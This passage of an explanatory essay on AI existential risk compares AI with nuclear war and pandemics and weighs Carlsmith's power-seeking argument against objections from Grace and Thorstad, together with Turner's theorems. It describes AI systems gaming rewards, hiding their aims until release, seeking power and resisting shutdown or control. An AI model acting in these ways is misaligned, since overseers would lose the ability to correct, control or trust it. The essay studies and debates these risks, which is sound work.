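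Words like "meaningful" and "significantly" are vague too, but evaluators can give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each gets. No comparable experiment could settle whether a system is superintelligent. A bigger problem with these thresholds is that the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it has crossed them.

Lawmakers have mostly chosen triggers that are easier to check. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and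 material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them, without meaningful human oversight;
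- evaded the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature took a similar approach in the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, but set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. None of these definitions requires anyone to decide how intelligent a model is. California's definition includes a form of loss of control, defined by what the model does.

Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to ability. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If so, two years after a model is trained with 10²⁶ operations, a developer could train an equally capable one with about a ninth as many, which is well below California's limit.

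### A ban needs a definition

Anyone who wants to prohibit superintelligence has to define it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement defines it as AI that outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. That is clear enough for a public appeal, but a treaty would also have to specify how to test for superintelligence and who would decide whether a system qualifies.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called for such a treaty in the magazine *Persuasion*. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* replied in its subtitle that "You can't ban something that doesn't exist," but many countries prohibit human reproductive cloning even though there is no confirmed case of anyone cloning a person. Those laws work because scientists know which procedure to forbid, whereas nobody knows which procedure would produce superintelligence. A ban based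 on performance would be hard to enforce in time, because nobody can show that a system outperforms all humans until someone has built it.

One solution is to ban something that comes earlier, such as large training runs. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a draft international agreement that would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors could check compliance without deciding what superintelligence is. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times that much computation, so the limit would rule out training runs far smaller than GPT-4's. Supporters can defend this as a safety margin, since better algorithms will produce more capable systems from the same amount of computation. Still, the ban is much broader than the word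 "superintelligence" suggests, and someone who supports the 2025 statement could reasonably reject it.

Deterrence between states would also need an agreed threshold. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to threaten sabotage, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, against any rival whose AI project looks like a bid for dominance. They list defining "escalation thresholds" among the "wicked problems", which have no clear criteria for success. If one government sees a large training run as ordinary commercial research and another sees it as the last step before superintelligence, their disagreement over the word could lead to an attack.

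## Do nuclear war and pandemics have a known mechanism that AI lacks?

Within weeks of the 2023 statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war, several critics asked how a machine could kill everyone.

In *How Could AI Drive Humanity Extinct?*, the computer scientist Nello Cristianini wrote that the signatories had "given us no tangible scenario". Of the eight kinds of risk on the Center for AI Safety's website, which include manipulated news and oppressive regimes, he could see how only one, weapons, might lead to extinction. Even in that case, the center's main worry seemed to be chemical weapons, which treaties already ban. "Extinction is a very specific event which calls for very specific explanations," he wrote, and he thought the people who make the claim should supply them. Without them, he saw only a general alarm that nobody could act on.

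Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told readers of his newsletter, The Batch, in June 2023 that he couldn't see how AI could cause extinction. In that letter, *Existential Risk?*, he promised to ask people who could see how. He reported their answers in October in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. They had suggested that someone might use AI to make a bioweapon, or that an AI system might wipe people out inadvertently, as people have wiped out other species. Ng found these arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific". He said they amounted to "it could happen", and that he could not disprove them, just as he could not prove that radio waves from Earth will never lead hostile aliens to us.

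In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how people would know that they were entering a "danger zone". He has money at stake, since TIME reports that his firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022, but these are good questions. He also called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI isn't alive and doesn't want anything. This argument is much weaker, because the smallpox virus didn't want anything either and it killed hundreds of millions of people in the 20th century.

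These critics are asking for several different things:

- a scenario, meaning a series of steps from the present to the catastrophe with no gaps;
- a tested causal model, meaning one that puts numbers on the steps and that someone has checked against measurements;
- a precedent, meaning that something similar has happened before;
- a point of intervention, meaning a step that people could block or a sign that tells them when to act.

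Cristianini wants a scenario and something to do about it, Ng wants a scenario detailed enough to judge how realistic it is, and Andreessen wants a tested model and a warning sign. Precedents are a large part of why nuclear war and pandemics seem so much better understood than AI risk, though none of the three explicitly asks for one.

The comparison can also mislead if the outcomes differ. When people say that nuclear war has a known mechanism, they usually mean that we know how it would kill vast numbers of people, but Cristianini asks how AI would kill everyone.

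### From the explosion to the last survivor

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of six hazards that could devastate or end civilisation: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND researchers reviewed the evidence on each in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which describes the direct effects of nuclear weapons as relatively well understood.

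A nuclear blast wave crushes buildings, and the wind behind it tears them apart. The heat burns people in the open and starts fires, which can merge into a firestorm. The bomb also gives off gamma rays and neutrons that pass through the walls of ordinary buildings. If it explodes at ground level, radioactive debris falls over a wide area. Physicists have measured these effects in tests. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed about 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of 1945.

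Estimated death tolls for a large nuclear war come from models. During the Cold War, these often predicted hundreds of millions of quick deaths in an all-out exchange between the superpowers, and tens of millions even in a limited one. The models add up the measured effects of single bombs, so much of the uncertainty is about how many weapons each side would fire and at which targets.

Hundreds of millions of deaths would still leave most people alive. Fallout could in theory kill the rest, but it would take a very large number of bombs. In 1976 the physicist Bernard Feld estimated that a ground-level explosion with one megaton of fission yield would spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometres. At that rate, it would take 60,000 such bombs to cover the world's land. Global stockpiles peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the late 1980s, but most were far smaller than a megaton,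 and people in good shelters could survive anyway.

Fallout that spreads through the whole atmosphere would be harder to escape, but it would take even more bombs to deliver a lethal dose. By the early 1960s, 92 megatons of fission had given people an average dose of about 0.1 rem, a unit of radiation dose. If the dose rises in proportion, reaching a lethal 500 rem would take roughly 500,000 megatons, while a large war between superpowers might release 10,000.

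The main worry today is nuclear winter. Burning cities produce smoke containing black soot. Sunlight heats the soot and lifts it into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The soot can stay there for years, blocking sunlight, so temperatures and rainfall drop and harvests fail.

Scientists have observed parts of this chain, but never the whole. Hiroshima had a firestorm, and smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 rose into the stratosphere much as the theory predicts. Researchers disagree about how much soot there would be. Willis and colleagues consider a war in which 50 bombs of 15 kilotons, about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, hit every city of at least ten million people. If nearly all the soot reaches the stratosphere, the total there could approach 165 million tonnes. If only 6 per cent does, as another research group calculated, the total would be less than 10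 million.

Lili Xia and colleagues estimated the resulting famine in 2022. They modeled how different amounts of soot would affect the climate, crops and fisheries, and assumed that countries would stop trading food. They found that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

Five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive. The asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs put 750 to 2,500 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, at least four times RAND's worst case. Some mammals and birds survived it. Willis and colleagues therefore think nuclear war with any existing or foreseeable arsenal is unlikely to cause extinction. They quote Alan Robock, a leading researcher on nuclear winter, who expects that civilisation would be gone but that "we probably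 couldn't make ourselves go extinct that way".

The start of the chain is poorly understood too. A nuclear war would usually begin with a decision to launch, and nobody has a tested model of when leaders would make one. Estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80 per cent. The mathematician Martin Hellman puts it at about 1 per cent a year, or 54 per cent by 2100. So the known mechanism of nuclear war covers only the middle of the chain, from the explosions to hundreds of millions of deaths.

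### A late discovery and a false alarm

Even that part of the chain took decades to work out. After 1945 some people feared that radiation would cause enough mutations to threaten the species, but research in the 1950s showed that this fear was greatly exaggerated. In the mid-1970s analysts at the US National Research Council proposed that nuclear explosions would produce nitric oxide, which would damage the ozone layer and expose people to more ultraviolet light.

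Paul Crutzen and John Birks first pointed out in 1982 that smoke from the fires could darken the sky. The following year Richard Turco and colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated how cold it would get and called the result nuclear winter. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years by then, and if the famine models are even roughly right, nuclear weapons experts had spent those decades unaware of the way the weapons could kill the most people.

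In 1960, no one had a good explanation of how a war between the superpowers could starve people in neutral countries, but it would have been wrong to conclude that those countries were safe. This example gives only limited support to the case for AI risk, because everyone in 1960 already knew that nuclear weapons could destroy cities. Nuclear winter, discovered later, made a proven danger worse. Most of the other ways people thought a nuclear war might devastate countries outside it turned out to be impossible or improbable.

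Physicists could reject one early fear about nuclear weapons because it was so specific. In 1942 Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing heat that would fuse more nitrogen until the reaction had spread through the whole atmosphere. This had no precedent, and a single bomb might have killed everyone. Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague compared the energy fusion would add to a patch of hot air with the energy the patch would lose as radiation. They reported in 1946 that the losses would always be larger, so the reaction would die out.

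The calculation did not quite settle the question. According to *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Konopinski and his colleagues acknowledged a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and they wanted more research. Their report came a year after the first bomb test, although other physicists on the project had done similar calculations beforehand. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The paper questions whether any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. The roughly 500 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere since then are better evidence that the reaction does not spread.

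This case supports the critics' request for detail. The physicists came close to proving a negative because Teller had named a reaction whose energy they could calculate. Ng said that ruling out extinction by AI was like trying to prove a negative, and the bare claim that "it could happen" gives nobody anything to calculate. The case also shows why a precedent is too much to ask for, since nobody would have survived a burning atmosphere to learn from it.

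### Where an epidemic stops

Doctors have watched diseases spread from person to person in many outbreaks and counted the deaths. The Black Death killed 30 to 50 per cent of Europe's population in the 14th century. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed at least 50 million people and possibly 100 million, roughly 3 to 6 per cent of everyone alive. By one estimate, the plague that began in 541 under the emperor Justinian had reduced the population of the affected areas by 50 to 60 per cent by 700, although historians dispute such high figures.

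A simple model shows why even a terrible epidemic tends to leave survivors. Each infected person passes the disease to a certain number of others when nobody is immune, and epidemiologists call this number R₀. As the epidemic goes on, more of the people whom an infected person meets have already had the disease, so each case causes fewer new ones. If everyone mixes at random and nobody changes their behaviour, then

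$$1 - z = e^{-R_0 z}$$

where z is the share of the population that eventually catches the disease and 1 − z is the share that never does. The table applies this to a world of 8.3 billion people.

| R₀ | Disease that spreads about this easily | Share infected | People never infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1918 influenza | 80% | 1.7 billion |
| 3 | Original strain of COVID-19 | 94% | 490 million |
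| 5 | Smallpox | 99.3% | 58 million |
| 15 | Measles | 99.99997% | 2,500 |

In a simple epidemic model, a disease that killed everyone it infected would still leave nearly half a billion people alive if it spread like the original strain of COVID-19. It would leave very few if it spread like measles, but no known disease is both that infectious and that deadly. Rabies kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms but almost never passes between people, while measles rarely kills well-nourished children. The model also leaves out the fact that people stay at home, close borders and live on remote islands. A fungal disease has probably wiped out about 90 species of amphibians, but nobody has observed anything close to that in humans.

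Someone who engineered a pathogen might try to combine traits that don't occur together in nature. Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence for assessing the risk from laboratory accidents or deliberate attacks. An influenza pandemic in 1977, which killed about 700,000 people, may have started with a laboratory accident or a botched vaccine trial. No deliberate attack has killed nearly that many. Governments still plan for engineered pandemics, and few people call that unscientific, even though engineered pandemics don't meet the standards that natural ones do.

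### AI beside the other hazards

Willis and colleagues treat AI as fundamentally different from the other five hazards because it has "no inherent kinetic or physical effect". An asteroid hits the Earth and a pathogen makes people ill, but AI makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". Malicious people could use it, or it could influence an important system in ways that nobody intended. For example, a faulty AI system might give a leader a false warning of incoming enemy missiles, and the leader might retaliate.

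In cases like these, AI needs very little mechanism of its own. If it helps someone make a pathogen, everything after the release works as in any other pandemic, and researchers can test whether the help makes a difference. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues changed an AI drug-discovery system to seek out toxic molecules, and it suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. One of the researchers cautioned that synthesising the molecules would be another barrier. Ng's first route is therefore less vague than he thought, at least up to the point of mass death. Cristianini's point that treaties ban chemical weapons is also not very reassuring, because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned them.

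Willis and colleagues were much more sceptical about AI taking power for itself. They saw no compelling evidence that this could happen within 30 years and described such scenarios as "thought exercises". They also found it unclear how a catastrophe would follow if people lost control of a very capable system, a question that other RAND researchers took up in 2025. In their table of ways to manage each hazard, Willis and colleagues marked recovery from an AI catastrophe as "not applicable" because the possible pathways and outcomes were so uncertain.

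The objection that an AI has no physical effects is weaker than it seems, because a general's order has none either until someone obeys it. An account of AI takeover still has to explain which people or machines would carry out the AI's plans, whereas an account of nuclear war can start with missiles that already exist.

The assessment also partly answers Cristianini's complaint that nobody can act on a general alarm. It recommends keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring AI systems after release and staying able to withdraw them. None of this requires knowing exactly how a catastrophe would unfold. London built the sewers that ended its cholera epidemics when many of its officials blamed the disease on bad smells. But Londoners could see whether the sewers worked by counting cholera deaths, and nobody can check safeguards against an AI takeover that way.

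Experts still disagree about whether AI poses an existential risk. Three of the five who answered the question in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) said no.

### What Ord's estimates rest on

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord ranked AI far above the better-understood hazards. He estimated the chance that each would cause an existential catastrophe within about a century:

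| Hazard | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 |

These figures cover more than extinction, and Ord warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Willis and colleagues list his nuclear estimate as 0.01 per cent, but his book gives 0.1 per cent.

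His evidence differed greatly between hazards. For natural hazards, he could use humanity's survival for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 100 chance of killing us off each century, the chance of lasting this long would be about 2 in a billion, so the real risk must be much lower. For nuclear war, he relied on what scientists know about nuclear winter, and thought that New Zealand, for example, would probably survive one.

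He had neither a survival record nor a physical model for AI. He started from AI researchers' view that machines had about an even chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century, and he thought such machines might well end up in control. His overall figure of 1 in 10 implies that he put the chance of catastrophe at about 1 in 5 if such machines arrived. AI tops his list because of that judgement, so anyone who finds it unconvincing has little reason to accept the ranking.

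People can disagree about the probability of a catastrophe even when its mechanism is well understood. Willis and colleagues cite a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which specialists put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55 per cent. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 0.074 per cent, about a seventh as high.

### A hazard that can plan

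| Hazard | Scenario | Tested causal model | Precedent | Point of intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large asteroid | Complete | Good for orbits, rougher for effects on climate | Mass extinction 66 million years ago | Find it early and deflect it |
| Nuclear war | Complete as far as mass death | Tests for the explosions, disputed models for the famine | Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but no large nuclear war | Arms control, shelters, food stocks |
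| Natural pandemic | Complete as far as mass death | Good for spread and death rates | Black Death, 1918 influenza | Vaccines, quarantine |
| Engineered pandemic | Mostly complete | Good only for what follows the release | Possibly the accident of 1977, no large attack | Laboratory security, vaccines |
| People using AI to attack | Same as for the weapon, plus AI's help | Some tests of AI's help | No catastrophe | Safeguards on AI, controls on materials |
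| AI takeover | A sketch with gaps | None | None | Human oversight, monitoring, a pause in development |

As critics say, nuclear war and natural pandemics have a known way of killing enormous numbers of people, and an AI takeover doesn't. But nobody has shown how any of the three would kill the last survivors. A critic who rejects extinction by AI for that reason should be just as doubtful about extinction by nuclear war, as Willis and colleagues are.

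The final step is so hard for bombs and viruses partly because they can't search for survivors in shelters or delay an outbreak until vaccine factories have closed. Willis and colleagues conclude that nuclear weapons could probably cause extinction only if someone designed and used them for that purpose. This may be physically possible, since a few hundred of the 10,000-megaton bombs that Teller proposed in 1954 might be enough. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn argued that a government could build such a "doomsday machine" and might want to.

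Proponents fear that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its aims deliberately. It could look for survivors if they were in its way, and try another route if people blocked one. A precedent for one route, or a tested model of it, would then be little help in predicting what the system would do next. Military planners already have this problem with human enemies, who can respond to missile defences by building more missiles.

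However, a hazard that plans also needs more explanation. Proponents have to explain why an AI system would have aims that conflict with human survival, and how it would get the means to act on them. Nuclear war and pandemics don't need the first explanation, because bombs and viruses can kill people without a motive.

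## What chain of causes do proponents propose?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith tried to explain both where a dangerous AI system's aims would come from and how it could act on them. Carlsmith, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the explanation into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
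|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
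| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent but left the six original figures in the report.

None of the premises mentions superintelligence. Carlsmith requires only that the systems make plans, understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. Machine J might meet these conditions. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, call reasoning like Carlsmith's the Problem of Power-Seeking and treat it as one of two influential arguments that AI could be catastrophic.

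### Systems that plan and act

Carlsmith's 2021 forecast of 65 per cent for the first premise looks low after GPT-6 Astra. He gave 80 per cent to the second, that people would have strong incentives to build such systems, because many valuable jobs seem to require planning. Planning might also emerge from training even if nobody intended it. He left the other 20 per cent for the possibility that collections of specialised tools could do those jobs just as well.

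Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts objects in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that "goal-directed" is a vague term. Grace compares different ways to keep a room at a comfortable temperature. A thermostat only turns the heating on and off. A perfect "utility maximiser", which always does whatever it expects to lead to the best outcome by its own standard, might renovate the house, pay for research into heating and eventually build a mining empire. Most systems would fall in between. Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It would do the job reliably without looking for strange new ways to do it.

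Maximisers are dangerous because they have a use for nearly every resource, but companies may want something much more like the tidying robot. If so, the argument changes the meaning of "goal-directed" halfway through. Grace adds that a maximiser with slightly wrong goals would cause its owner trouble long before it threatened the world. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways.

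Some proponents expect systems with inconsistent preferences to turn themselves into maximisers, because the inconsistency leads to losses. Suppose a system likes apples more than bananas, bananas and oranges equally, oranges more than pears, and pears more than apples. A trader could lead it round in circles, charging it small fees for swaps. The system therefore has a reason to change its preferences, but Grace points out that it may do this badly. If it decides that oranges are worth the same as pears, its preferences are still circular, because it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas the same as pears, and prefers pears to apples.

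Carlsmith would reply that he never assumed a maximiser. His argument only requires systems that plan well enough to identify power as useful. People are far from perfect maximisers, and some have seized control of countries. The market has also moved towards systems that act. In 2022, Grace described a possible future in which customers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, which already looks dated because companies now sell coding agents. But she still has a good point that the degree of goal-directedness matters, since an agent that finishes a program and then stops is goal-directed enough to sell but may not be dangerous.

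### Aims that nobody chose

Developers train a modern AI system by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers in a network so that the system's behaviour scores better. They don't write its aims into it directly. If two different aims would produce the same behaviour during training, both get the same score, and the developers can't easily tell which one the system has.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and they compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants. It gave them a taste for sugar because sweet food contained energy, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. Someone who knew only what evolution was selecting for would have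 struggled to predict that. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to acquire equally strange preferences and, once they have the power, to satisfy them in ways that leave no place for people.

The comparison is imperfect because evolution had no plan, while developers can inspect a system's behaviour, change the training and try again. But they may still reward the wrong thing, as when a simulated agent meant to keep tomatoes watered put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see the dry ones. They may also reward the right thing while the system learns a different aim. One agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

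*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes both cases and accepts that training will sometimes produce unintended aims. Thorstad doubts that these aims will be bad enough for the proponents' argument. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that values something else enough to accept human disempowerment to get it.

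Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and induces tumours in every living person to speed up its trials. When Thorstad put this idea to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, it refused and replied that its goal would be to save lives and not to cause unnecessary harm. Thorstad takes this as evidence that systems trained on human writing will not misread instructions as crudely as the early examples suggest.

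That is a good reply to the worry that AI will take people too literally. It is much weaker evidence about what a system would do if it had power, because a machine with terrible aims could give the same answer. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would gain little by announcing its plans. A system can also know what is moral without caring about it, as Dung argued about the machine that writes excellent ethics papers.

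Yudkowsky once argued that human values are "fragile" because leaving out just one, such as our dislike of boredom, might lead an AI to fill the future with endless repetitions of a single perfect moment. Grace replies that a face without a nose also looks badly wrong, but AI systems that have learned from many photographs almost never forget the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. She thinks omitting the dislike of boredom is the kind of mistake people make when they write down values by hand, and that systems that learn from examples may match human values much more closely.

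However, nobody can yet inspect a trained system and reliably identify its aims, the way anyone can see whether a generated face has a nose. Grace acknowledges that training might produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until people release it. Its real values could then be almost anything.

### Why power would be useful

Proponents argue that a system with strange aims could not pursue them without interfering with people. They base this on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, which Steve Omohundro argued for in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. For example, a system that runs a shipping company and one that proves theorems can both do more with extra money and computing power, and neither can continue its work if someone switches it off.

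Aims that seem compatible can also conflict. Grace imagines one agent that wants everything to be red and another that wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but if there is not enough energy to finish both projects, the agents would compete for it.

For Carlsmith, this separates AI from hazards like radioactive contamination, which doesn't resist the people who clean it up.

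Thorstad thinks proponents run together three claims of very different strength:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- Many intelligent agents will probably pursue so much power that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded.

He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people who want money also want to rule the world. So even if power is useful for nearly every goal, an agent won't necessarily seize as much of it as possible.

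Grace adds that gaining power takes effort, which may outweigh its benefits. Owning the universe might help her find a romantic partner, but trying to take it over would take far more effort than that goal justifies. Similarly, an AI system trying to increase Amazon's market share might never find that murdering everyone was its best option. Power may also come too late to be useful. Someone who wants only to win a timed chess game has no use for an investment that will pay off in ten years.

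The usual reply is that taking power might be much easier for an AI system than for a person. Grace agrees that it probably would be, but asks whether it would be easy enough to turn a laughable plan into the best one. That depends on how capable the system is, what its goals are and when it aims to achieve them. Thorstad's own restraint depends on his other values. If training gives AI systems similar scruples, instrumental convergence adds little danger. If it doesn't, only the effort and the risk of getting caught would hold them back.

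### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues wanted to replace intuitions about power with proofs. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. An optimal policy is a way of choosing moves that earns the most reward over time.

Suppose a robot can either shut itself down for good or enter a flat with three rooms. Once inside, it can stay in any room or move to any other whenever it likes. Each room and the shutdown state has a different reward, and the four rewards can be assigned in 24 ways. A very patient robot will settle wherever the reward is highest, which is the shutdown state in six of the 24 cases and a room in the other 18. If the flat had nine rooms, shutdown would be best in only one case in ten.

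Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose two moves lead to separate regions, and the options in one region include a copy of all the options in the other. Then the move to the larger region is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards. They also define the power of a state:

$$\text{Power}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s) - R(s)\right]$$

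- s is the state the agent starts in.
- V\*(s) is the most reward it can earn from then on, with later rewards counting for less.
- R(s) is the reward for the starting state. The formula subtracts it because power concerns the future.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now.
- 𝔼 means the average over the reward functions the agent might have.
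- The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being shut down has a power of 1/2. Standing in one of the three rooms has a power of 3/4, because the highest of three random numbers is 3/4 on average. Having more options gives an agent more power in this sense, whatever the agent does with them.

Real AI systems are not perfectly optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the results to many other ways of making decisions. For example, a robot that chose at random among all the places that are good enough would still end up in a room three-quarters of the time, averaged over the 24 cases.

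In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner traces the tendency to seek power to symmetries in the environment, without attributing human motives to machines. He makes no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale. He later regretted focusing on optimal policies, though he still thinks his theorems offer interesting insight into the goals a system might hold internally.

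Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. In the theorems, "power" means the ability to achieve one's goals, so a robot whose goal is to save the whales would seek it too. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Keeping options open might even be a reason to leave people in charge of their own lives, because, as the philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out, an agent that disempowered humans might have fewer agents left to interact with.

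Thorstad also shows how easily the counting can give the opposite result, by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the robot counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the flat has three rooms, a patient robot will prefer Dreamland in ten cases out of 13. So either developers can make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent will see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, in which case counting states is little help in predicting what it will do.

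Thorstad's most damaging objection is that counting the possible rewards doesn't show how likely each one is. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those numbers were swapped, he would rob her, but he didn't get his values at random. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more ways to assign the numbers so that he commits a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Developers likewise train AI systems towards particular kinds of behaviour instead of assigning rewards at random.

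This means the theorems can't be used to forecast what a superintelligence would do. Thorstad also expects a superintelligence to learn enough about morality to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, but it might reach that conclusion and not care. The theorems show that staying switched on is the best choice under most of the possible reward functions for such an environment, and how a system is trained determines whether it ends up with one of the exceptions.

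### Releasing the system

A dangerous system can do little damage while it stays in a properly sealed test environment. Carlsmith therefore asked whether systems that would seek power could still seem attractive enough to deploy. He gave a probability of only 40 per cent to the premise that such systems would be much easier to build than safe ones. Developers might remove much of the danger just by training hard against any power-seeking they could see, and he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems.

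Testing could fail if a system behaved well only until its release. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists as a separate condition that some systems must know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith regards such deception as possible but "fairly specific", because the system must care about what happens after its release, have enough to gain from the deception, and fool people who are probably watching for it.

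Companies might also release a system they have doubts about because it is profitable, because they overestimate their control over it, or because a competitor is about to release one. Grace replies that a system is less useful if nobody understands it. Customers who can't tell whether it shares their aims have a reason to pay for people with simpler tools instead, even if that is somewhat slower.

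That reason would restrain most buyers, but one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. If ten developers each independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding back a dangerous system, the chance that all ten did so would be about 35 per cent. In practice their decisions would not be independent, because a public accident could make all of them more careful and competition could make all of them less careful.

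Carlsmith estimated a 65 per cent chance that power-seeking would then cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina. He expected smaller incidents to come first, so damage on that scale would occur only if people had failed to learn enough from them.

### Why people might not correct the mistake

A trillion dollars of damage is very far from the end of human control, and Carlsmith gives good reasons why people might keep the damage from escalating to that point. If AI systems stole money or seized infrastructure, people might contain each incident. Companies could then recall products, legislators could pass new laws, and governments could agree to ban some systems. Humanity has given up useful technology before. Nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors, and ethical objections have kept people from cloning humans.

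Carlsmith describes several ways in which these responses could fail. If AI improves very fast, perhaps because it does much of the research itself, people will have little time to learn from each incident. Safe systems may also cost more or work less well, in which case careful developers fall behind careless ones. Or a system may behave well for years because open resistance is not yet worth the risk, which could change if other systems cause enough disorder.

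Grace doubts that greater intelligence would give AI systems the power to resist correction. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day for a pot of water, with Bob, an average person today who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob can do more because he lives in a society that lets him use what millions of other people have discovered. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, and hiring the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann did not make the work quick.

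An AI system would also depend on what society allowed it to have. If it can't own property, vote or collect wages, the money it earns goes to its owner. Many people might distrust it. Money, allies and a good reputation can matter more than intelligence, and Grace points out that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

This makes it doubtful that one system slightly smarter than a person could take over. It gives less reason to doubt that Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies could, since they would be a society of their own. Grace agrees that AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating with one another. She also thinks the total amount of thinking AI does matters a great deal, because systems as capable as a million human civilisations could probably take over, while systems that together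 were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't.

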